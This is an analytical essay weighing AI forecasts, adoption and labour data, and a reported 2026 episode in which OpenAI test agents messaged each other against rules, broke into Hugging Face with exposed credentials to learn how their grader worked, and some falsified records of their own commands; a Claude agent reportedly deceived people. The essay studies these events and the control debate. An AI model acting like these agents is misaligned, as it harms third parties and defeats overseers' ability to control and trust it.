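The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had also been much less worried about AI. In 2022 their median estimate of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts.

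The follow-up found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk, so being wrong about the speed of AI progress doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about the danger. The finding doesn't show that they were right about it either, because the tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and someone could score well overall without understanding AI.

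Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. Early in the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's AI model Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). A single miss proves little, since an outcome with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But when nearly all the misses are underestimates, forecasters should move their dates earlier.

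Daniel Kokotajlo, who is at the other end of the debate, has a different sort of record. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions he made in 2021 about the years to 2026 "eerily accurate". They say that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this. One person's record is weak evidence, but it fits the view that capabilities can advance quickly without society changing to match.

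### Mathematics and AI research

The Riemann announcement came after other AI results in mathematics. De Neufville once thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August 2026 they were solving important open problems in mathematics, and he dropped the objection.

These results count against the idea that neural networks can only recombine what is in their training data, at least in any sense that would stop them from doing original mathematics. The solutions couldn't have been in the data, because nobody had found them. The AI may have combined known techniques in new ways, but mathematicians do that too. Marcus can still point out that proofs are unusually easy to check, so a system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. That is much harder in a hospital or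 a negotiation.

AI did less well in a test that Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The models failed to devise a method for training AI that matched a recent human one.

This test is closer than mathematics to the work that recursive self-improvement would require. An idea for training a model may sound good but fail, and finding out takes money and computing time. The result therefore gives some support to Erdil's view that AI research is messier than writing code, and to the skeptics' view that today's models lack something researchers have.

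But it is only one task, and skeptics who rely on it should remember how quickly AI drew level with professional forecasters after losing badly to them.

### Why the timelines should move more than the risk

The evidence has gone most against deep-learning skeptics' claim that current methods would soon stop improving at abstract reasoning. Anyone who expected AGI late mainly for this reason should now expect it sooner. The evidence has done little to weaken their doubts about AI's abilities in the physical world, and Epoch AI's test does not rule out that AI still lacks the ability to do open-ended research. But if AGI means matching people at cognitive work, robots' poor dexterity is not a reason to expect a long delay.

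Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to revise their timelines, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. But the results weaken their claim that AI can far outperform people at only a few tasks, such as chess. Persuasion by text may be another such task, and mathematics may be becoming one. None of the tests measured how quickly hospitals or courts change, so the results don't affect the argument from slow adoption.

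These results should affect estimates of conditional risk much less. An AI system that proves theorems may be easy or hard to control, and we can't tell which from its proofs. If the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project became certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but didn't change their estimate of conditional risk, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. An earlier arrival could still raise conditional risk by leaving less time to prepare, as many experts believe, but that is a separate argument about institutions.

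Persuasion is a partial exception, since people can't keep control of an AI system that can talk them out of controlling it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned system could influence its auditors. Their experiments also suggest that limiting how much and how fast a system can write to its overseers would be an easy precaution.

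## What adoption and economic data show

Data has not settled whether AI is spreading quickly. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called the debate "surreal" because they completely disagreed with AI's boosters, who saw unprecedentedly rapid adoption, and each side seemed to grow more certain as more evidence came out.

The two sides read adoption data differently partly because they count different things. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and in September 2026 OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion. These numbers mainly measure deployment, or how fast a company can make a capability available to people. To measure diffusion, we would also need to know how long people use AI and what they use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of its users used them on any given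 day.

That example also shows that some barriers can fall quickly. GPT-5 switches to longer reasoning automatically when needed, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this dramatically increased the use of reasoning models. This product change got people to use an ability most of them had ignored, but getting a hospital to reorganize its wards would take more than a change to a product.

They make the same distinction about doctors. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is far below the 76% that Alexander cited for doctors who had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The two figures measure different things, since a doctor who tried a chatbot once could count toward the 76%. The 12% figure is also two years old, so it's a poor guide to what doctors do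 today.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. They object because Facebook was of little use until people's friends had joined, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. The slowdown didn't last, though, and ChatGPT had 800 million users in October 2025.

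### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

The best comparison with earlier technologies comes from nationally representative US surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. In August 2024, nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), 20% had adopted the internet after two years, and 20% had adopted the personal computer after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

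A PC was expensive and someone had to install it, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. If AI still spread no faster at work than the PC did, something other than access probably slowed it. This supports the slow-adoption argument more than the adoption rates alone suggest.

Use has kept growing since. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week but only a quarter used it every day, so about 15% of Americans were daily users. Dror Poleg, who tracks the survey by Bick and his colleagues, writes that the share of employed adults who had used AI in their jobs during the previous week rose from about 30% in late 2024 to almost 40% in the second quarter of 2026. Other surveys show different trends, and one found that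 use at work had fallen.

At least one worker in five uses AI in more than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of job tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations and less than 3% of tasks. People doing nearly the same job could mostly use the same models, so the models' abilities can't explain why some use AI and others don't. Management may explain part of the difference. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and linked them partly to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage people to use AI.

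The figures for businesses look lower. Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the share in August ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. A firm counts as a user if it used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, even if only one employee used it to draft emails.

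Two details of the Census survey make it easy to misread. It normally measures the share of firms rather than workers, so a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The bureau also changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording and about 18% at the end of the year under the new one, so joining the two series makes it look as if use doubled in six months.

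Business use was growing fast before the change too. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Since then it has risen by about three percentage points in five months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of US firms would be using AI in some way by about 2030.

### Whether AI makes people faster

Surveys of time saved rely on people's estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, and those estimates may be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI's effect on how long tasks take. The abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a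 confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

This result applies to tools from early 2025 and to experts working on code they knew very well, who probably had the least to gain, but people often quote it as evidence that AI doesn't make programmers more productive. A follow-up that began in August 2025 had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't clearly show that AI helped.

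METR thinks its follow-up understates AI's effect. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

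An experiment can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show a saving of 5% instead of 20%.

AI seems to have become so useful that this trial could not reliably measure its effect. The remaining evidence on speed comes mostly from developers' own estimates of how much AI helped them, and METR's first study found such estimates unreliable. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) mentions other experiments that found large gains on specific tasks, especially for less experienced workers.

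### Jobs and wages

Humlum and Vestergaard studied whether such gains affect pay and employment. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations where AI chatbots should matter most, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

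By December 2024, using a chatbot had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, even among people who used one daily or said it saved them a lot of time. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. But people's work was changing. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbot and offered training, 28% of workers used a chatbot every day. In workplaces with any of these initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work.

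This is good evidence that adoption can come well before its economic effects. But the records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, before companies had agents that could complete long tasks on their own.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used newer US payroll records, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

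Young workers fared differently. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The declines came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and they occurred where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

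Brynjolfsson and his colleagues warn that they haven't shown AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the payroll data.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but that firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the decline. If AI was replacing young workers, one would expect adopters to cut back most. Other firms may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon, but higher interest rates or a slump after the pandemic's hiring boom could also explain a decline at both kinds of firm. The Danish figures don't explain why the American gap kept widening in 2026. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* found that permanent hiring of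 young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

The newest American evidence is more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The results were the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one.

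These results can all be true. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer and becomes a site manager is missing from the payroll figures for exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. If AI is responsible for the payroll gap, it is because firms left vacancies unfilled, which requires much less reorganization than the changes Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

### Acemoglu's forecast and newer ones

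The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known skeptical forecast in 2024. He predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks. The productivity gain from AI is roughly the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI takes over or speeds up, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, a 14% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy would raise productivity by 0.7%. His estimate is small because he thinks most of the tasks exposed to AI are of low value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both. His forecast therefore depends on a judgment about what AI can do, and progress since 2024 counts against that judgment more than against the slow-adoption argument.

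Early surveys already seem hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's forecast. In late 2024, the workers surveyed by Bick, Blandin and Deming reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. Labor makes up roughly 60% of costs, so if all the saved time had gone into useful output, productivity would have risen by about 0.8%, slightly more than Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. But METR's first trial is a reason to distrust such reports, and workers don't always use the time they save productively.

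Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review several other estimates, which the table sets beside Acemoglu's.

| Forecast | What it measures | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | Under 0.07 points a year for ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Level of productivity and GDP | 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| OECD | Labor productivity in highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for ten years |
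| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year |

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues also collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary Americans. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in standard medium-run forecasts.

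On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by then, yet the economists expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, similar to growth after the Second World War. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the experts as a whole attributed about half of that decline to AI.

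Like Narayanan and Kapoor, many economists expect advanced capabilities to arrive early but affect the economy gradually. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. Believers in a fast transformation would reply that the economists haven't taken the scenario seriously. If AI can do research and build more of itself, some growth models predict an unprecedented acceleration, but there is no past case to test them against.

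### Slow diffusion or an early stage

US labor productivity, the output per hour worked, rose 2.1% over the year ending in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so the three quarters before it must have averaged about 1.6%. The 2.1% growth over the year is close to the US average since the late 1940s and fits the normal-technology view, as did the average growth and low unemployment that Thompson cited in May.

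It also fits the early stage of a fast change. The table shows two hypothetical futures in which productivity would grow by 1.9% a year without AI, and AI adds 0.2 percentage points in 2026. AI's contribution then grows by 0.1 points a year in the slow future and doubles every year in the fast one.

| Year | Productivity growth, slow | Productivity growth, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
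| 2027 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 2028 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 2029 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2030 | 2.5% | 5.1% |

Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody could tell these futures apart in 2027, and it would still be hard in 2028.

The work of adopting a technology can hide its effects for even longer. If a firm of 100 people has five of them spend a year rebuilding its procedures around AI while the other 95 work as before, the firm sells 5% less and its measured productivity falls, although it may be preparing for a large gain. Economists call such a dip followed by a rise the productivity J-curve. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish firms show signs of this dip, with a lot of spending on training and oversight and no effect yet on hours or pay. They may be right, but the dip would look much the same whether the later rise was steep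 or shallow.

A reasonable test would be average US productivity growth from 2028 to 2030. In the table, it is 2.4% in the slow future and about 3.8% in the fast one. An average above 3.5% would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades, unless something other than AI explained it. An average of about 3% would be weak evidence either way, because computers and the internet, which are normal technologies, produced similar growth around 2000. An average near 2% would show that predictions of AI transforming the economy this decade were wrong, but a transformation could still come in the 2030s.

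We might learn the answer sooner from how much workers use AI. At least half of workers currently use it on less than 3% of their job tasks. If at least half used it on a quarter of their tasks by the end of 2028, organizations would be changing much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If at least half still used it on less than 10%, their account would look strong, particularly if the models had kept improving.

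These figures concern the impact date, and they are relevant to danger only where it depends on wide adoption. They give no reason to worry less about cyberattacks or about AI companies using their own models to build better ones. The few companies that could build models this way barely affect the results of a survey that counts every US business equally.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should base each decision on the evidence relevant to it. Help for workers can wait for observed effects such as lost jobs or changes in productivity. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether this changes existing risks, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. They suggest revising long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Either could happen while four out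 of five American businesses were still not using AI.

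## The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether people can keep AI under control, which economic data can't show. In a loss-of-control incident, AI agents act outside the limits their operators set. In the largest incident that summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

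In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. Within a week the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6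 Sol, which was already public.

The trouble started with tasks that nobody could solve. The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the flag cannot be reached through the named flaw. Agents rarely gave up on these. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

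Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said they did it to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got each flag, so they spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

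Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but that it served the goal. Another reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. A different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. More than 90% of the 533 agents already exchanging messages before the attack quickly joined in. The discussion under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one agent that called the plan malicious and refused.

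The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, and the questions they agreed on with the company didn't cover how good its safeguards were or how far the break-in went. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

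The incidents affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic reported three on July 30, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented a fourth, involving Claude Mythos 5. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) says that in the first three, an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave Claude models internet access. In the fourth, the testers had given the model access on purpose.

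### Three meanings of "tool"

The July attack bears on each of the three claims that people make when they call AI a tool.

The incidents fit the claim that AI has no goals of its own fairly well. People had set the agents the goal of passing a test, and nearly everything the agents did can be traced to that goal. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and took up goals that other agents passed to them. A number of them, without any person asking, ran experiments that would give the group information but were likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

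The incidents count more against the claim that people can withhold autonomy from AI, because withholding something requires a barrier that works. OpenAI had decided to withhold internet access and communication from the agents, but they got both anyway.

The claim that AI has little power unless someone gives it access and resources also looks weaker. The agents found working login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally left exposed online, so nobody had to give them an account. If an agent can use access that strangers expose by mistake, its operator can't limit its power just by being careful. Still, the agents had no way to stop people from taking back the access they had gained to many computers. Hugging Face was able to cut them off on July 13, and OpenAI eventually shut down the models.

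### Three readings of the same events

*Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two extreme interpretations, a new machine civilization and an ordinary security failure. Most of the serious disagreement is less dramatic and is about which failure mattered most.

Many AI safety researchers blame the incidents on poor alignment and expect the problem to grow. The agents understood that they were exceeding their task and did it anyway, and later models will be more capable and may learn to reason in ways people can't read. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if one of this level can't be contained. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that models were quickly becoming harder to monitor.

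OpenAI published some evidence for this reading. It found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training rewarded them. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. Ordinary training had therefore made the model worse in ways its developers didn't notice until they looked back. The next model won't necessarily be worse still, since a developer who knows about the problem can change the training.

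Security practitioners mostly blame neglected precautions. Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares the incidents to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community, in which OpenAI was working with something hazardous and let it leak. The comparison fits the sequence of warnings in the table, which is based on OpenAI's account and on Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

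| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access | Didn't shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which researchers traced to a test | Staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had administrator access to internal software | Made partial repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
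| July 19 | Another alert, after the attack | Began stopping the test, and shut down the research models on July 23 |

On July 29, 64 days after the first warning, OpenAI found one last copy of a model still running. The company says that the managers who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and reject the language of "rogue AI". They argue that a model has no independent intent and that its outputs result from human decisions. They call what happened a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held liable, and worry that investigators who ask why the model misbehaved will end up helping the company defend itself. By early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins also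 doubted OpenAI's candor, and said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's announcement was mainly publicity and only secondarily an apology.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, objects mainly to the talk of extinction. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with Lehmann (2026), he called the idea that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants the public to focus instead on specific near-term risks, such as cybersecurity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he says agents are different. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, blames both the panic and the hype on misleading metaphors. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, accepts that AI systems pose risks but denies that they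 are going rogue.

Some critics play down the incidents too much. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) writes that the agents weren't really hacking or cheating and that they coordinated as instructed. But OpenAI hadn't allowed these agents to communicate, although they may have done so because it had trained its models to collaborate on some tasks. The agents also used other people's credentials to run code on a company's servers, which security experts would call hacking whoever did it.

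The readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. The attack wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, so that they couldn't reach Hugging Face, or if the agents had stopped when they recognized that they were exceeding their task. The facts therefore don't determine which failure was the "real" cause. Someone who wants to hold OpenAI liable will naturally emphasize the isolation, while someone predicting how future models will behave will emphasize the agents' choices.

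Anthropic's fourth incident is harder to blame on poor isolation, because the model was supposed to have internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes what is presumably the same case, in which a Claude agent deceived people to get what it needed, a tactic known as social engineering. Anthropic blamed its incidents on one containment failure and two alignment problems: the models had rationalized their actions and recklessly pursued a narrow hacking goal.

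### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

Kapoor and Narayanan responded on September 14 with an essay of more than 13,000 words that takes a position between the safety and security communities. They agree with the security community that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't think 30-year-old security practices are enough for AI agents, and they say controlling agents will take new research as they become more capable. This puts them closer to the safety community than Nguyen and colleagues are, who see no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled.

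Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that alignment alone could not prevent such incidents, and some simple arithmetic supports them. If a company runs 1,200 agents that decide independently, and each refuses to take part in an attack 99.9% of the time, the chance that at least one takes part is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Real agents don't decide independently, because they share a model and influence each other, but in July that influence mostly made things worse.

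However, the same arithmetic makes agents harder to control. A method that contains one agent may fail against a thousand that can communicate, because it has to stop every agent that tries to get past it, and any agent that succeeds can share how with the others.

They want funding for research into better ways of controlling agents, for work to turn existing techniques into usable tools, and for changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They think companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to slow companies that "move fast and break things".

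Proponents of the normal-technology view don't accept that an agent outside its operators' control is catastrophic in itself. They think safety researchers assume an endless list of possible disasters, and they would rather identify particular dangers and build defenses against each. Defending against hacking is now urgent because agents can carry out a whole attack by themselves. The proponents recommend similar investment in defenses against biological and military risks.

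In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit three mistakes. They had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions, and they had neglected the risks of development and testing. They had also underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

The July attack shows why neglecting the testing stage matters. The model behind it had no outside users, so hospitals, courts and regulators had no chance to step in in the way the 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute had predicted.

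In admitting that they underplayed jaggedness, they changed their minds about capabilities. Narayanan used to cite jaggedness as a reason to expect gradual effects, because when AI can do only some of the tasks in a job, people move on to the others. But an attacker doesn't need AI to be good at everything. AI with very uneven abilities may be excellent at something dangerous long before it can replace an office worker.

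His view of hacking has changed the most. In April 2025 he thought the world was "in a pretty good place" on cybersecurity. He saw no signs then that the advantage was shifting from defenders to attackers as AI improved, but said such signs would persuade him that some level of AI capability is too dangerous to develop without further preparation. He and Kapoor now find it plausible that better agents will upset this balance, and think there is enough evidence to justify urgent action, which by his own standard moves him some way toward the people he was arguing with.

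### The continuity hypothesis

Narayanan made those remarks in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy. The magazine Asterisk published it in April 2025. In the same debate, he first set out the continuity hypothesis, which holds that dangerous AI behavior will appear in small, visible forms before large ones, so people will have time to respond.

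Cotra asked why he expected so much warning, and he gave three reasons. He thought progress would be continuous by default, and that people could help make it so through the right research and measurement. He also said that without the hypothesis, arguments for burdensome precautions would resemble the argument that aliens might land tomorrow. The third reason is a reason to want the hypothesis to be true, or to distrust policies that assume it is false, but it isn't evidence that warnings will come.

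The hypothesis also affected which safeguards Narayanan favored. He said people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, because safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. If weak models escape first, people can develop something like an immune system against stronger ones. A safeguard that prevents all small failures until it suddenly breaks could leave the world unprepared. OpenAI would have done better in July if it had followed his advice.

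Narayanan expected defenders to keep up with attackers by using AI themselves. Cotra replied that misaligned systems might coordinate with each other, so people couldn't count on some AI systems to keep others in check. Narayanan also expected most learning to happen through deployment, but Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so outsiders would see little of it until it was very powerful.

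Fifteen months later, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate were coordinating inside a company, running on a model that no outsider could use. Cotra had been right about where to look. But Narayanan had predicted that people would see such behavior early, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that they did. The behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reaction was fierce though the harm was fairly small.

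They are right that this was an early warning, but it supports the hypothesis less than they suggest, because both sides should have expected some small incidents first. Suppose someone thinks the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and that a visible, minor incident has a 95% chance of coming first if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Seeing such an incident should raise their confidence in the hypothesis only to 61%.

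The harm may also have been limited by the agents' goal at least as much as by their abilities. They had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and were looking for information about a grader. If they had been trying to destroy data or hold it for ransom, the same access would have let them do much more damage. The hypothesis would have better support if the agents had tried to cause serious harm and failed.

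The attack also didn't really test whether agents can hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in small trials, making the record show one command while they ran another. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not humans. They didn't hide their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the grader to read it. They may therefore have looked less able to deceive their overseers than they are.

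The warning was also later and less public than it could have been. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports an earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI chose not to disclose. Kapoor and Narayanan say agents had used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions. If agents break the rules only inside a company, the public may not find out, and people can't build defenses against something they don't know about. Narayanan partly anticipated this in 2025, when he said that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be too little of the right kind of measurement. In this case OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts, but its staff kept the tests going.

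Even a good warning may leave too little time. Suppose the first public incident does a thousandth of the damage of a catastrophe. People then have three years to prepare if the damage agents can do grows tenfold every year, but only 18 months if it grows a hundredfold. Progress is continuous in both cases, but a legislature might act in time only in the first.

### Revising one half of a worldview

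None of the three concessions affects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They revised part of their view on safety and kept their view on the economy, which is possible if the two are separable. This was reasonable, because a break-in at Hugging Face is little evidence of how fast insurers reorganize. The break-in may even support their view on the economy, since adoption will slow if companies become liable for their agents and customers become warier of them.

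The same event leads someone who reasons this way to think AI is more dangerous, but to expect its economic impact no sooner, or even later. This differs from the usual pattern, in which people who expect a late transformation are also less worried. It suggests that someone can believe adoption will be slow without being confident that AI is safe, and that this is true even of the two people who have done most to combine those views.

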